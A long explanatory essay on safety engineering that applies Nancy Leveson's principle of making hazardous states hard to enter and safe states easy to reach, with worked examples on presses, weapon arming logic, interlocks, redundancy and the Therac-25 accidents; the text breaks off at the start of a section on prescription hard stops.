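# Making unsafe states hard to enter and safe states easy to reach, and the limits of operator recovery

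## The rule and the terms it uses

Safety engineering tries to stop machines, plants and software from killing or injuring people or destroying property. Much of the work concerns the conditions, or states, that a system can be in, how it moves between them, and which of them can end in harm. Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has studied the safety of computer-controlled systems since about 1980. In *Basic Design for Safety Principles*, a lecture for MIT's course on system safety, Leveson (2006) gives this rule: "hazardous states should be hard to get into and safe states should be easy".

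Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, applies the same idea to the people who run a system. Actions that enhance safety should be "easy, natural, and difficult to omit or do wrong", and a single keystroke should be enough to leave an unsafe state. A companion rule is that a design should not depend on a person noticing a problem and correcting it in time. Both are maxims from engineering practice, and Leveson supports them with accident cases, not measured accident rates.

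### The terms, on one machine

A hydraulic press in a workshop has a steel ram that comes down and shapes a sheet of metal, a hinged guard that closes off the space under the ram, and two buttons that a worker uses to start and stop the stroke.

The *loss* is the harm to be prevented, here a crushed hand. Thomas (2013) also counts property damage, pollution and a failed mission as losses. A *hazardous state*, or unsafe state, is a condition of the system that leads to a loss if the surroundings are unfavourable. The press is in a hazardous state when the ram moves while the guard is open. This state counts as hazardous even if nobody is reaching in, because Thomas's definition assumes the worst surroundings.

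A *safe state* is a condition in which the system can remain, given its present surroundings, without leading to a loss. The press is in a safe state when the ram rests at the top of its stroke on a steel prop, which will hold it even if the oil pressure fails. Whether a state is safe depends on the system's surroundings. Leveson (2003) points out in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* that a nuclear power plant can rely on shutdown as its main safety measure, while an aircraft in flight often cannot.

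The *controller* is the person or program that issues commands, which here is the worker. The *process model* is the controller's set of beliefs about the current state of the process and the ways it can change, which the controller updates from feedback (Thomas 2018). These beliefs can be wrong. Leveson describes an operator of a US Air Force system who sent a command to open a relief valve, saw two lights come on, concluded that the valve had opened, and left the backup valve shut. The lights showed only that a signal had reached the relief valve. The valve had stayed closed, and the system exploded.

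*Operator recovery* means that a person notices a hazardous state or an error and returns the system to a safe state before a loss. For example, a worker sees that a guard is open and hits the stop button before anyone reaches in. The Air Force operator had a backup valve within reach but had no reason to use it.

### Three transitions

Everything that can happen to the press, as far as safety goes, comes down to three changes of state:

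- Entry, from safe to hazardous: the ram starts while the guard is open.
- Return, from hazardous to safe: the ram stops, or the guard closes.
- Loss, from hazardous to harm: a hand goes under the moving ram.

A designer has considerable influence over whether a system enters an unsafe state and whether it returns to a safe one. Whether an unsafe state leads to a loss depends mostly on chance circumstances, such as where people are standing, so the rule concerns states rather than accidents. The blog Entropic Thoughts gives the example of a flight that is delayed en route, fails several times to land, diverts, cannot land at the alternate airport either, and then must fly a long way to a third. Nobody would predict that sequence of events. It is much easier to foresee that an aircraft could be in the air without enough fuel to reach a usable runway, and a designer can work on that state without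 guessing which events will produce it.

A little arithmetic shows how the transitions combine. Suppose the press enters the hazardous state *n* times a year. While it is there, suppose that a hand arrives at an average rate *h* per hour and that something returns the press to safety at an average rate *r* per hour, both at random. The chance that the hand comes first is h / (h + r), so the expected number of losses a year is

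n × h / (h + r).

With ten entries a year, one crushed hand per hour of exposure and an average return time of one minute (r = 60), the formula gives 10/61 crushed hands a year, or roughly one every six years. If the return takes ten minutes on average (r = 6), it gives 10/7, more than one a year. The numbers are invented, but the formula includes both parts of the rule, making *n* small and making *r* large.

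Real workshops are more dangerous than the formula implies. People tend to open guards because they want to reach in, so *h* is high when the guard is open.

Shortening the time spent in a hazardous state helps for the same reason as a quick return to a safe state. Manufacturers once made nitroglycerine in large batches that spent two hours in the reactor. Leveson notes that small continuous reactors cut that time to two minutes.

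### The order of preference

Safety standards rank the ways a designer can deal with a hazard, and Leveson's lecture gives the usual ranking. The examples for the press are illustrative.

| Order | Step | Transition affected | On the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eliminate the hazard | None remains | Make the gap under the ram too narrow for a finger |
| 2 | Make the hazard less likely | Entry | Block the stroke while the guard is open |
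| 3 | Control the hazard once it occurs | Return | Stop the ram when someone presses a button or breaks a light beam |
| 4 | Limit the damage | The size of the loss | Cap the force of the ram |

Designers often cannot use the top-ranked option. Leveson applies the ranking to a mobile robot that inspects and waterproofs the Space Shuttle's heat tiles and could tip over when its arm is extended. A very heavy base would eliminate the hazard, but it would do more damage in a collision, and workers could not easily push the robot aside in an emergency. A wide base would also work, but the robot has to pass through doors 1.1 metres wide. The remaining option is stabiliser legs, with a requirement that the arm never extends until the legs are fully out. The legs create a new hazard, because the robot might drive off with them extended.

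Operator recovery belongs to the third step, because it starts only once the ram is moving with the guard open. Leveson says that recovery at that stage requires a safe state to exist and a warning to come early enough before the loss. She adds that in an emergency the operator may not have time to assess the situation, diagnose the fault, choose an action and carry it out. A designer who relies on the operator noticing has given up on steps one and two, usually without saying so, and is counting on a large *r*.

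Leveson does not rank the automatic equipment at the third step much higher. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) places protection systems, such as detectors, alarms and emergency valves, among the least effective and most costly approaches to safety. The paper cites Leveson's earlier textbook for this and gives no figures, so the claim is best read as the judgement of experienced engineers.

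### Passive and active safeguards

A passive safeguard keeps the system safe by being there, whereas some other safeguards have to detect something before they can work. When a passive safeguard fails, it fails into a safe state. The prop under the ram is a passive safeguard, and so are a train's air brakes. Air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst line applies them. The early Apollo missions flew to the Moon on a path that would have carried the spacecraft back to Earth if its engines had failed on arrival.

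An active safeguard must detect a hazard and then correct it. A light curtain that stops a press needs its sensor, logic and brake to work at the same time. Leveson prefers passive safeguards where they are available because they rely on physical principles, but they restrict the design more and are impossible to build for many hazards.

When a hazard requires an active safeguard, Leveson wants extremely reliable hazard detectors. To make a detector more reliable, engineers may add a device that tests it by simulating the hazard, and then a monitor that detects any interruption of the tests. She comments that the growing complexity makes the arrangement less likely to work when needed.

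Operator recovery is an active safeguard that relies on a person to detect the problem. Every objection to active safeguards applies to it, in addition to any doubts about how well people detect problems.

### Safety, reliability and ease of use

Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. It differs from safety, though people often treat the two as the same. Leveson illustrates the difference with an accident described by Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer. At a batch reactor in England, a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to the condenser. The programmers had instructions to make the computer leave all its controls as they were and sound an alarm if any fault occurred in the plant. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil,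 so it sounded the alarm and froze the controls, as specified. It had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water flow stayed low, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents through the relief valve into the air.

Every component worked as specified. The mistake was to treat "hold everything where it is" as a safe state. It usually was, but not right after the catalyst went in. Leveson's remedy is a very small change, which is to open the water valve before the catalyst valve.

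A system can also be unreliable but safe, like a train that stops because its brake line has burst. Dulac and colleagues say the same of operators who break a procedure to avert an accident. By contrast, they say, operators at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, followed their training in 1979 and a reactor accident resulted.

The word "easy" in the rule can be confused with ease of use, which is a different property. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. Its makers had let operators correct a typing mistake without re-entering the whole prescription, and later let them confirm that an entry was correct by pressing carriage return. Leveson and Turner (1993) judge in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that these conveniences came at the expense of safety. In her later account, *Medical Devices*, Leveson calls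 it unrealistic to have assumed that operators would check the values carefully before pressing the key. The operators also could not have caught the overdoses from the machine's readings, because the radiation saturated the dose detectors and they indicated a low dose.

One should not put too much weight on the keyboard, though, since Leveson and Turner regard the interface as a side issue in the accidents. The older Therac-20 contained the software error implicated in two of the deaths, but its hardware interlocks, which block an action while a given condition holds, limited the consequences.

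The rule requires that safe states be easy to reach and unsafe states hard to enter. On an aircraft carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing, but Dulac and colleagues observe that junior crew may make only decisions that move toward safety.

People stop taking the safe action when it disrupts work too much. Leveson describes an automated factory whose designers thought the whole plant could be shut down whenever someone entered, because they expected this to be rare. In practice, the robots needed human help several times a shift. Shutting everything down lost too much production, so the staff began walking in among live machines, and eventually one of them died. Leveson advises designing systems to block erroneous actions, but she warns that they must not prevent an operator from stepping in when the designers' assumptions are wrong.

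### Where the idea comes from

The problem is older than Leveson's wording. Between 1952 and 1966 the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft, and 8,547 people died in them. Investigators blamed most of the accidents on pilots. Many flight engineers disagreed and argued that safety had to be part of the design, like stability or structural strength.

Intercontinental missiles came next. They had no pilots, so their accidents could not be blamed on pilot error. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles exploded in their silos within 18 months of entering service. In one silo accident that Leveson recounts from an Air Force manual, engineers had carefully designed the way into the hazardous state, with elevator counterweights for raising a fuelled missile to the surface, but not the way out. They had not considered that a crew who did not fire the missile would have to lower it with the fuel still aboard. The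 drive held until the last five feet, and then the missile fell. The discipline called system safety grew out of these programmes, with a first Air Force specification in 1962 and a military standard, MIL-STD-882, in 1969.

Kletz, who spent his career at the British chemical company ICI, argued from the 1970s for "inherently safer" plants. An article in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International explains the term as avoiding hazards instead of controlling them with protective equipment or procedures. It advises managers to accept people as they are and change the plant.

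The same article describes a radioactive leak into the sea from the Sellafield nuclear site, which became a public controversy in 1984. The company believed it could pump unsuitable liquid back from its discharge tanks. But the return route ran through part of a ten-inch sea line before narrowing to two inches. The liquid flowed so slowly through the wide pipe that solids settled in it and later washed out to sea.

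Designers of everyday objects and of computer systems independently reached similar conclusions. In *The Design of Everyday Things* (1988), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman described forcing functions, constraints that stop a person from taking the next step until an earlier one is right. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless someone has explicitly granted it. They reasoned that a design mistake in such a system tends to lock out a legitimate user, whose complaint reveals the mistake. In a system that allows everything except what is on a list, the same sort of mistake lets the wrong person in and may never be discovered.

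## Why dangerous and protective commands need opposite logic

Fail-safe defaults accept one kind of mistake to avoid a worse one, and designers face the same choice with the commands that a controller sends to a machine. In Leveson's terms, a *hazard-increasing* command moves the process towards a more hazardous state, as arming a weapon does, and a *hazard-reducing* command moves it towards a safer one, as disarming the weapon does. Either command can arrive unwanted or fail to arrive when needed. An unwanted arming command can kill people, while a missing one usually just spoils the mission. With disarming, it is the missing command that can kill people, because the weapon stays armed.

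Leveson therefore recommends opposite logic for arming and disarming a weapon. Arming should require several inputs, so that no single slip or short circuit can cause it. Any one of several triggers should be enough to disarm the weapon, so that one broken sensor or actuator cannot prevent it. Any failure in the control loop should also block arming, including the loss of any sensor reading that could have blocked it. Elsewhere in the book, she advises providing several ways out of an unsafe state and only one way in, although the printed sentence mistakenly gives the same direction twice.

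A press built like this would start only if the guard switch read "closed" and the worker pushed the start button. It would stop if the worker pushed the stop button or if anything broke the light beam. The computer at the English batch reactor handled the catalyst and the cooling water the same way, holding both flows fixed after a fault. Under Leveson's rule, a fault would have blocked further catalyst but still let the cooling water flow increase.

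### Two channels

Suppose two channels, each consisting of a sensor with its wiring and logic, can each issue a command. On each mission, a channel issues the command without cause with probability 0.001 and fails to issue a needed command with probability 0.01. These figures are invented, and we assume for now that the channels fail independently.

If the weapon arms only when both channels send an arming signal, spurious arming requires two false signals, with probability 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001. If either channel can disarm it, failure to disarm requires both channels to fail to send the signal, with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Similar calculations give the other entries in the table.

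| Voting rule | Command comes without cause | Needed command fails to come |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Both of two must agree | 0.000001 | 0.02 |
| Either of two is enough | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| Any two of three must agree | 0.000003 | 0.0003 |

Each two-channel rule reduces one error and doubles the other. Requiring both channels to arm the weapon raises failures to arm from one mission in 100 to one in 50. Letting either channel disarm it raises needless disarmings from one mission in 1,000 to one in 500.

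The equivalent of a needless disarming in a plant is a needless shutdown. If the probabilities applied to each day of operation, a plant with one shutdown channel would shut down needlessly about once every three years. With two channels, either of which could shut it down, this would happen about every sixteen months. Leveson lists spurious operation among the limitations of redundancy, along with extra weight, cost and maintenance.

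The wrong rule makes two channels worse than one. If disarming required both channels, it would fail twice as often as with a single channel.

Two-out-of-three voting is a common compromise. It misses three times as many needed shutdowns as the either-of-two rule but cuts false shutdowns by a factor of almost 700. It also needs a third channel and a voting device, which can itself fail.

### Failures with a shared cause

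Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 is correct only if the channels fail independently, and real channels share power supplies, designs, weather and technicians. In a *common-cause failure*, one cause makes several safeguards fail, such as when a technician sets both sensors wrong on the same afternoon.

Suppose that 10% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both. These shared failures contribute 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the probability of failing to disarm. The remaining failures are independent and contribute (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, eleven times the figure for independent channels. A third channel hardly helps if the shared cause disables it as well, because it makes the independent part negligible but leaves the 0.001 unchanged. With the same 10% share, spurious arming becomes a hundred times as likely, at about 0.0001. Once a system has two channels, a designer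 gains more by separating them than by adding another.

An extensive quantitative analysis of the Air Force system that exploded had assumed that its two relief valves were unlikely to fail together. But the faulty wiring lit the "open" light whether or not the main valve had opened, so any failure of that valve would keep the backup shut too. If each valve failed once in 100 demands, multiplying those rates would give a one in 10,000 chance of losing both, but the actual chance would be close to one in 100. Leveson adds that no one could have quantified the probability of the wiring error, which limits how far one can trust any figure for shared causes, including the 10% above.

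Designers can make the second channel different from the first, but Leveson warns that they must plan the differences carefully to remove dependencies. This is especially hard with software, because a software error is a design error that every copy of the program contains. One of her examples is the Ariane 5, a European rocket whose main and backup navigation units ran the same software and failed from the same error on its first flight. Programs that separate teams wrote to the same specification have also shared many faults. According to Leveson, neither data nor theory supports the claim that voting among such programs achieves ultra-high reliability.

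The extra machinery can even become the main source of trouble. In flight tests of a NASA experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, every software problem came from the code that managed the redundancy.

### Commands that are dangerous in one state and protective in another

The same command can reduce the hazard in one system state and increase it in another. Reverse thrust helps stop an aircraft on the runway but is dangerous in the air. On the Airbus A320, software kept pilots from using it until sensor readings met certain criteria for a landing. This was meant to prevent accidental deployment in flight, the presumed cause of an earlier accident.

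In 1993, an A320 landed on a wet runway at Warsaw and its wheels skimmed over the water. The readings did not meet the software's criteria for activating the braking system, so the software held the system back until it was too late, and the aircraft hit a bank at the end of the runway. Leveson counts the software's behaviour as one of several factors in the accident.

The software had, in a sense, followed Leveson's rule, since it lacked evidence of a landing and blocked a command that would have been dangerous in flight. On the ground, however, the same command was protective, so no default is safe both before and after touchdown. Designers could let any one of several signs of a landing unlock the brakes, but each additional sign is another way to unlock them in the air. Leveson concludes that a design must settle who has final authority when the pilot and the computer disagree.

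Some protective commands can also cause harm. Leveson mentions the emergency destruct facility on a French weather balloon, which is harmful if activated by mistake. It makes little sense to let any single signal trigger such a command.

### From commands to losses

Voting changes how often a system enters a hazardous state and how reliably it leaves that state. A designer needs the rate of losses to compare the two effects. The formula for crushed hands at the press is one case of a general result.

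Let the system enter the hazardous state *a* times a year. While it is there, in any short interval *dt*, it suffers a loss with probability *b dt* and returns to safety with probability *r dt*. The chance that neither has happened by time *t* is e^(−(r + b)t). Adding up the chance of a loss over all later moments gives

∫ b e^(−(r + b)t) dt = b / (r + b), with *t* running from zero to infinity.

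The expected number of losses a year is therefore

a × b / (r + b).

A hypothetical plant enters a hazardous state 12 times a year. From that state, a loss takes an average of 10 minutes to occur (b = 0.1 per minute) and recovery takes one minute (r = 1 per minute). Although recovery is ten times as fast, one entry in eleven ends in a loss, or about 1.1 losses a year.

If the owners will accept only 0.01 losses a year, or one a century, no more than one entry into the hazardous state in 1,200 may end in a loss. Meeting that limit through faster recovery alone would require an average recovery time of about half a second, which is too short for a person to notice a problem, decide what to do and act. If recovery still takes one minute on average, the plant may enter the hazardous state only once in about nine years. The owners could also combine the two approaches, with one entry a year and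 an average recovery time of six seconds.

Halving the number of entries into the unsafe state always halves the losses, which is more than halving the recovery time achieves. The difference is large when recovery is slow. In this example, cutting recovery time from ten minutes to five reduces losses by only a third.

A device that normally acts within half a second may also fail to act at all. If it fails on a fraction *f* of entries, and each of those ends in a loss, the number of losses a year becomes

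a × [f + (1 − f) × b / (r + b)].

With 12 entries a year and one shutdown channel (f = 0.01), the plant has 0.13 losses a year, thirteen times the target. Two independent channels, either of which can shut the plant down (f = 0.0001), reduce this to about 0.011, or about 0.023 if 10% of their failures share a cause. When recovery is already this fast, making it more dependable helps more than speeding it up further.

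These formulas assume that the rates *b* and *r* stay constant and that loss and recovery do not influence each other. If a tank instead always bursts exactly ten minutes after its valve sticks, while recovery remains random with an average of one minute, only e^(−10) of the entries, about one in 22,000, end in a burst. At 12 entries a year, that is one burst in roughly 1,800 years. Bursts are about 2,000 times rarer than in the first example, although the averages are the same.

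Errors in the other direction are more worrying. Records of successful recoveries leave out cases that nobody noticed in time, so their average is too optimistic. A power cut might both create the hazardous state and silence the alarm. Hazardous states can also cluster, leaving one crew to deal with two at once. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how many accidents a plant will have.

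### When information is missing

According to Leveson, most accidents involve unusual modes of operation such as start-up, shutdown and fault handling. These are also times when the controller's process model is likely to be out of date. A designer has to decide beforehand what the controller should do when it lacks information.

The simplest rule is to start in a safe state and require a deliberate change to leave it. Leveson's examples are a missile that operators arm only when it is near the target, and nuclear shutdown software whose variables stay at "trip", the value that signals a shutdown, until the program changes them. If the program hangs before changing them, they still signal a shutdown.

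Variables that describe the controlled process should start as "unknown", both at first start-up and after a pause. Suppose someone switches off the Space Shuttle tile robot's computer while the robot's stabiliser legs are extended, then retracts the legs by hand. If the computer restarts with the old value, "legs extended", it may swing out the arm and tip the robot over. If the value is "unknown", the computer must wait for a new reading, and the designer must specify how long it waits and what it does if none comes.

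Information can also arrive while a system is offline. Leveson describes an aircraft that crashed while taking off from the wrong runway at Lexington Airport. The National Flight Data Center had sent out details of temporary taxiway changes, but they reached the chart company's computers while these were offline. The company's software reported only information that arrived during business hours, Monday to Friday, so the crew's charts did not match the airport.

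Old commands can be as dangerous as old data. During a test of the B-1A, an American bomber, an engineer in the cockpit commanded the weapons bay door to close. A mechanic working on the door had engaged a mechanical block, so the door did not move, but the command remained active. Several hours later, when the work was finished and the block was removed, the door closed and killed the mechanic. Leveson's account is second-hand, taken from a 1981 conference paper by Clif Ericson.

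The block worked while it was in place, but it only delayed the command. If the command had expired after, say, ten seconds, closing the door would have required a new one. Leveson wants a time limit on every input and command. When a step in a sequence such as arm, aim and fire cannot happen in time, the system should alert the operator to the delay, or cancel the whole sequence and report the cancellation. Time limits matter most for commands that increase a hazard, since a late "disarm" is usually harmless.

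Designers should also never treat the absence of an "armed" signal as proof that a weapon is disarmed, because a cut wire would stop the signal too. One remedy is to send separate signals for "armed" and "disarmed." If both or neither appear, something is broken. The safe assumption then depends on the decision being made. People deciding whether to approach the weapon should assume it is armed, while the firing circuit should treat it as not armed.

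For a similar reason, Leveson advises against using a bare 1 or 0 to represent "safe" and "armed", because a common hardware failure can turn one into the other. A failure like this occurred in June 1980, when US command headquarters received warnings of a major nuclear attack. A communications system had been sending command posts routine test messages that reported 000 land-based and 000 submarine-launched missiles, and a failed chip changed some of the zeros to twos. The military prepared to retaliate, but officers checked the warning sensors directly, found that they had detected no missiles, and cancelled the alert. It happened again three days later. Engineers then changed the test messages to report only whether the communications system was working.

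## Barriers that keep a system out of hazardous states

Removing the missile count from the test messages eliminated the hazard, because no chip failure could then turn a test message into a false attack warning. Most hazards are harder to remove, so designers also use *barriers*, physical or logical features that prevent a hazardous state or make it harder to enter. In the formula a × b / (r + b), a barrier reduces *a*, the number of entries into the hazardous state per year.

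This section describes barriers roughly from strongest to weakest, though a well-maintained barrier of a weaker type can work better than a neglected one of a stronger type.

### Removing the hazard or the error

A designer can remove a hazard by choosing a safer material, simplifying the system or, as Leveson suggests for chemicals, keeping less of the dangerous substance on hand. None of these measures depends on a working sensor or an attentive person. The main weakness is that the replacement may bring its own hazards.

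The Space Shuttle tile robot was meant to remove a hazard. Leveson explains that workers injected a toxic waterproofing chemical by hand into about 17,000 tiles on the Shuttle's underside, wearing heavy suits and respirators in a crowded work area. A robot would keep them away from the chemical, but anyone still working nearby could be hurt if it tipped over or ran into them.

If the hazard has to stay, a designer can sometimes make the dangerous mistake physically impossible. For example, two cables with differently shaped connectors cannot be plugged into each other's sockets. Colour coding is weaker, because it only makes a wrong connection easier to notice. Shaped connectors fail when someone uses an adapter. They also fail when the factory attaches a connector to the wrong cable, because the cable then fits only the wrong socket.

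### Lockouts, lock-ins and interlocks

A *lockout* blocks access to a dangerous state. Examples include fences around blades and high-voltage equipment, software firewalls, and limits on a user's authority. A *lock-in* keeps a system or person in a safe state, as a seat belt or a speed governor does. A cage around an industrial robot can be both, since it keeps people away from the arm and catches anything the arm throws.

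Lockouts tend to fail when someone needs to get past them, usually for maintenance. Lock-ins can trap people. The magnetic refrigerator latch, which Leveson lists as a fail-safe device, avoids this because it holds the door shut but opens when someone pushes from inside.

Leveson calls an *interlock* an inhibit if it blocks an action, such as starting a car when the gear selector is not in "park". She calls it a sequencer if it enforces an order of actions, such as the start-up steps for machinery.

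Suppose that 200 times a year, workers try to start a press with its guard open, and the interlock fails to block one attempt in 1,000. The press then enters the hazardous state 0.2 times a year, or once every five years on average. If workers come to trust the interlock and stop checking the guard, the number of attempts may rise and cancel some of the benefit.

Leveson gives several rules for interlocks. The hazardous function must stop if the interlock fails, and staff must be able to see which interlock stopped the machine. An override for testing must not stay on when normal work resumes. Before restarting, the machine must confirm that it is in a safe state instead of carrying on from where it stopped.

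### The tile robot in full

The tile robot shows how a designer gets from a hazard to a set of interlocks. Its stabiliser legs give rise to two constraints:

1. The arm must never be extended unless the legs are fully out.
2. The base must never move unless the legs are fully in.

Leveson then checks whether each command would be dangerous if given, withheld, given at the wrong time or stopped too soon. The table summarizes her results for stability and movement.

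| Command | Dangerous to give when | Dangerous to omit or cut short when |
|---|---|---|
| Extend legs | The base is moving | The arm is about to extend |
| Retract legs | The arm is not fully stowed | The base is about to move |
| Extend arm | The legs are not fully out | Never, as far as stability goes |
| Retract arm | Never, as far as stability goes | The legs are about to retract |

Counting the possible states is a useful check. The legs can be in, out or partway, the arm can be stowed or not, and the base can be still or moving, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. The two constraints allow only five, and these form a single chain:

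driving – parked with legs in – legs partway – legs out – arm out

The robot must pass through every state between driving and working on a tile, and it must return the same way. This chain of states also rules out driving with the arm out, which neither constraint covers.

The base may drive only if the legs are fully in, and the legs may extend only if the base has stopped. The arm may extend only if the legs are fully out, and the legs may retract only if the arm is fully stowed. Stopping the base and retracting the arm are always allowed because both reduce the hazard.

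These rules can still fail if separate programs control the base and the legs. Suppose the robot is parked with its legs in, and commands to drive and to extend the legs arrive at the same moment. Each program checks the current state, finds its condition satisfied and goes ahead, so the robot drives while its legs are extending. To prevent this, one interlock must handle both commands and refuse the second until the first has finished.

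The interlock also needs feedback about the legs' actual position. Leveson warns that a controller may assume the legs are out because it sent the command some time ago. The Air Force operator who trusted the valve lights made a similar assumption. One sensor could detect when the legs are fully out and another when they are fully in. If neither gives a signal, the legs are partway or a sensor has failed, and the robot should neither drive nor extend its arm. If both give a signal at once, there is certainly a fault in the equipment.

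If a sensor fails while the arm is extended, the interlock should keep the legs where they are, prevent further extension and still let the arm retract. Cutting all power would be a poor response because it would leave the arm in the air.

Leveson's first version of the design includes an operator who supervises the robot's movements, but she notes that it may be impractical for one person to monitor everything the robot does. The interlocks protect people even when the operator is looking elsewhere.

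### Stepwise control

Some systems exist to perform a dangerous action, so an interlock cannot forbid it outright. Leveson recommends splitting such an action into steps, with feedback after each one, so that the controller can test its assumptions and stop before serious damage occurs. The steps for a weapon might be to arm, aim and fire. An operator who finds after aiming that the target is wrong can still disarm the weapon.

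This protection depends on a real check between the steps. An operator who habitually enters all three commands in one burst is effectively giving a single command. The intermediate states can also be dangerous, which is one reason such sequences have time limits.

### The unique signal

Leveson's most elaborate example is the nuclear weapon, whose safety depends on it not working. Designers isolate the critical parts and keep the weapon inoperable, for instance by removing an arming pin. They also require a *unique signal*, a pattern complex enough that an accident is unlikely to produce it. Nobody can protect an entire communications system against every credible fire, crash or act of sabotage, so designers make the weapon respond only to the right pattern.

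A reader inside the weapon compares the incoming pattern with a stored one and passes on the arming signal only if they match. Leveson's diagram shows a pattern made of two kinds of pulse, AABABBB. Seven pulses allow 2⁷ = 128 patterns, so a random string of seven has a 1 in 128 chance of matching. With 24 pulses, the chance is about 1 in 16.8 million.

Noise can eventually match even a long pattern if the reader keeps checking new strings. At 1,000 random strings a second, a 24-pulse match would turn up in under five hours on average. A reader that locks after one wrong string removes this danger. Real faults, however, are not random. A short circuit is likely to produce a constant or repeating signal, so a designer would avoid patterns like AAAAAAA or ABABABA. Leveson also requires that engineers be able to analyse and test the reader, and that it respond safely in abnormal conditions.

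The source of the signal needs its own barriers, because anything that triggers the source will produce the correct pattern. A correct pattern is good evidence that a person intended to arm the weapon, but it is no evidence of whether that person was right to do so.

### Confirmation prompts

A confirmation prompt is also meant to check that the operator intends an action, but the response is very weak evidence of intent. The operator usually presses the same key for every prompt, harmless or dangerous, and soon does so out of habit. Approval prompts for AI agents, which require a person to permit an agent's next action, are a recent form of confirmation prompt.

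Typing a critical value twice gives much better protection, because the computer can compare the entries. Leveson points out that software cannot otherwise detect a small typing error unless the error makes the value unreasonable.

Suppose an operator mistypes one entry in 100, and two wrong entries match one time in ten. The probability that an error gets past double entry is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or one case in 100,000. If the operator instead types the value once and looks carefully at the prompt only one time in ten, nine errors get through in every 1,000 cases, 900 times as many. These figures are invented, and they omit errors that double entry can't catch, such as when an operator misreads the prescription and types the same wrong number twice.

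### The Therac-25

In the Therac-25, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) weakened two of these barriers by replacing hardware interlocks with software and double entry with a key press. AECL installed eleven of the machines in the United States and Canada. According to Leveson and Turner, six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

The machine gave two kinds of treatment with one electron beam. For electron treatment, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. For X-rays, a beam with roughly 100 times the current struck a target, and a filter absorbed much of the resulting radiation. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into place. The hazardous state was a strong beam without the X-ray equipment in its path.

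The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits to monitor the beam, along with mechanical interlocks. In the Therac-25, AECL replaced many of these with software checks. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out programming errors, yet put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion without justifying the number.

In the original Therac-25 design, operators set some treatment values by hand in the treatment room and typed them again at the console. The computer allowed the treatment only if the two sets matched. Operators complained that this took too long. According to *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's paper, AECL then let them copy the treatment-room values by pressing the return key. The comparison could not catch an operator's mistake in a copied value, because the computer was comparing the setting with itself.

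On 21 March 1986, a patient at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, came for an electron treatment of 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. The operator typed "x" for X-ray by habit, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e". She then pressed return several times to move past the other values, which were correct. The screen showed "beam ready", and she turned on the beam.

Leveson and Turner explain that one routine used the treatment mode to set the beam, while another used it to position the turntable. The first routine had finished reading the mode before the operator corrected it, but the second used the corrected mode. This left the turntable set for electrons while other settings remained from the X-ray prescription. The software appears to have had no check for this mismatch, the same kind of gap that lets two programs move the tile robot's base and legs at once.

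The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", with a reading of 6 dose units out of the 202 requested. The operator was used to harmless interruptions, so she pressed "P" to proceed, and the beam struck the patient again as he was getting up to find help. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Later simulations put his dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died five months later. On 11 April, the same operator made and corrected the same mistake while treating another patient, who also received an overdose and died three weeks later.

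Operators were poorly placed to recover from malfunctions. The manual did not explain the malfunction codes, and a therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that her instructors had told her of so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that a Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students began using it. After the Tyler accidents, he traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions, which triggered the same software error as at Tyler. The hardware kept the beam from turning on, so the error only caused delays. Accident history rarely offers anything closer to a controlled comparison, although the Therac-20 and Therac-25 differed in other ways too.

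After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, an independent consultant had already recommended that AECL add a separate device to verify the turntable's position. Canada's radiation regulator asked for one that November. It also asked that a dose-rate malfunction end the treatment, so that the operator could not resume it by pressing "P". AECL did neither at the time, though it did cut the number of permitted retries from five to three. It also changed some switches and software, and told hospitals that this had improved safety by at least five orders of magnitude.

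The turntable device might not have prevented the Tyler overdoses, since the turntable's position matched the corrected prescription. Ending the treatment after the first malfunction might have spared the first Tyler patient the second burst, but it probably would not have saved his life. The cause of some of the other accidents remains uncertain. *Therac-25*, an online reprint of part of Leveson and Turner's account, notes that no one can determine which software errors were involved in three of the six.

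After another overdose in January 1987, caused by a different software error, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped relying on software corrections alone. Leveson and Turner report that the agency required a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that would detect an unsafe level of radiation and shut off the beam after a single pulse. An FDA official, Ed Miller, wrote that he would not be surprised to see more software errors but was confident the new features would prevent catastrophic results.

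Leveson and Turner conclude that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) writes that software still often replaces hardware interlocks in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons. She had also recently reviewed interfaces that let operators turn off alarms without leaving any sign for the next operator.

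### A hard stop on prescriptions

The Therac-25 accidents suggest that operators ignore weak prompts, but they cannot show how much better a strong prompt would work. Hospitals have tested this with software for ordering drugs. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a literature review, defines a *soft stop* as an alert that the user can usually dismiss just by acknowledging it, and a *hard stop* as one that blocks the order or lets it through only after significant further action, such as a call to a pharmacist.

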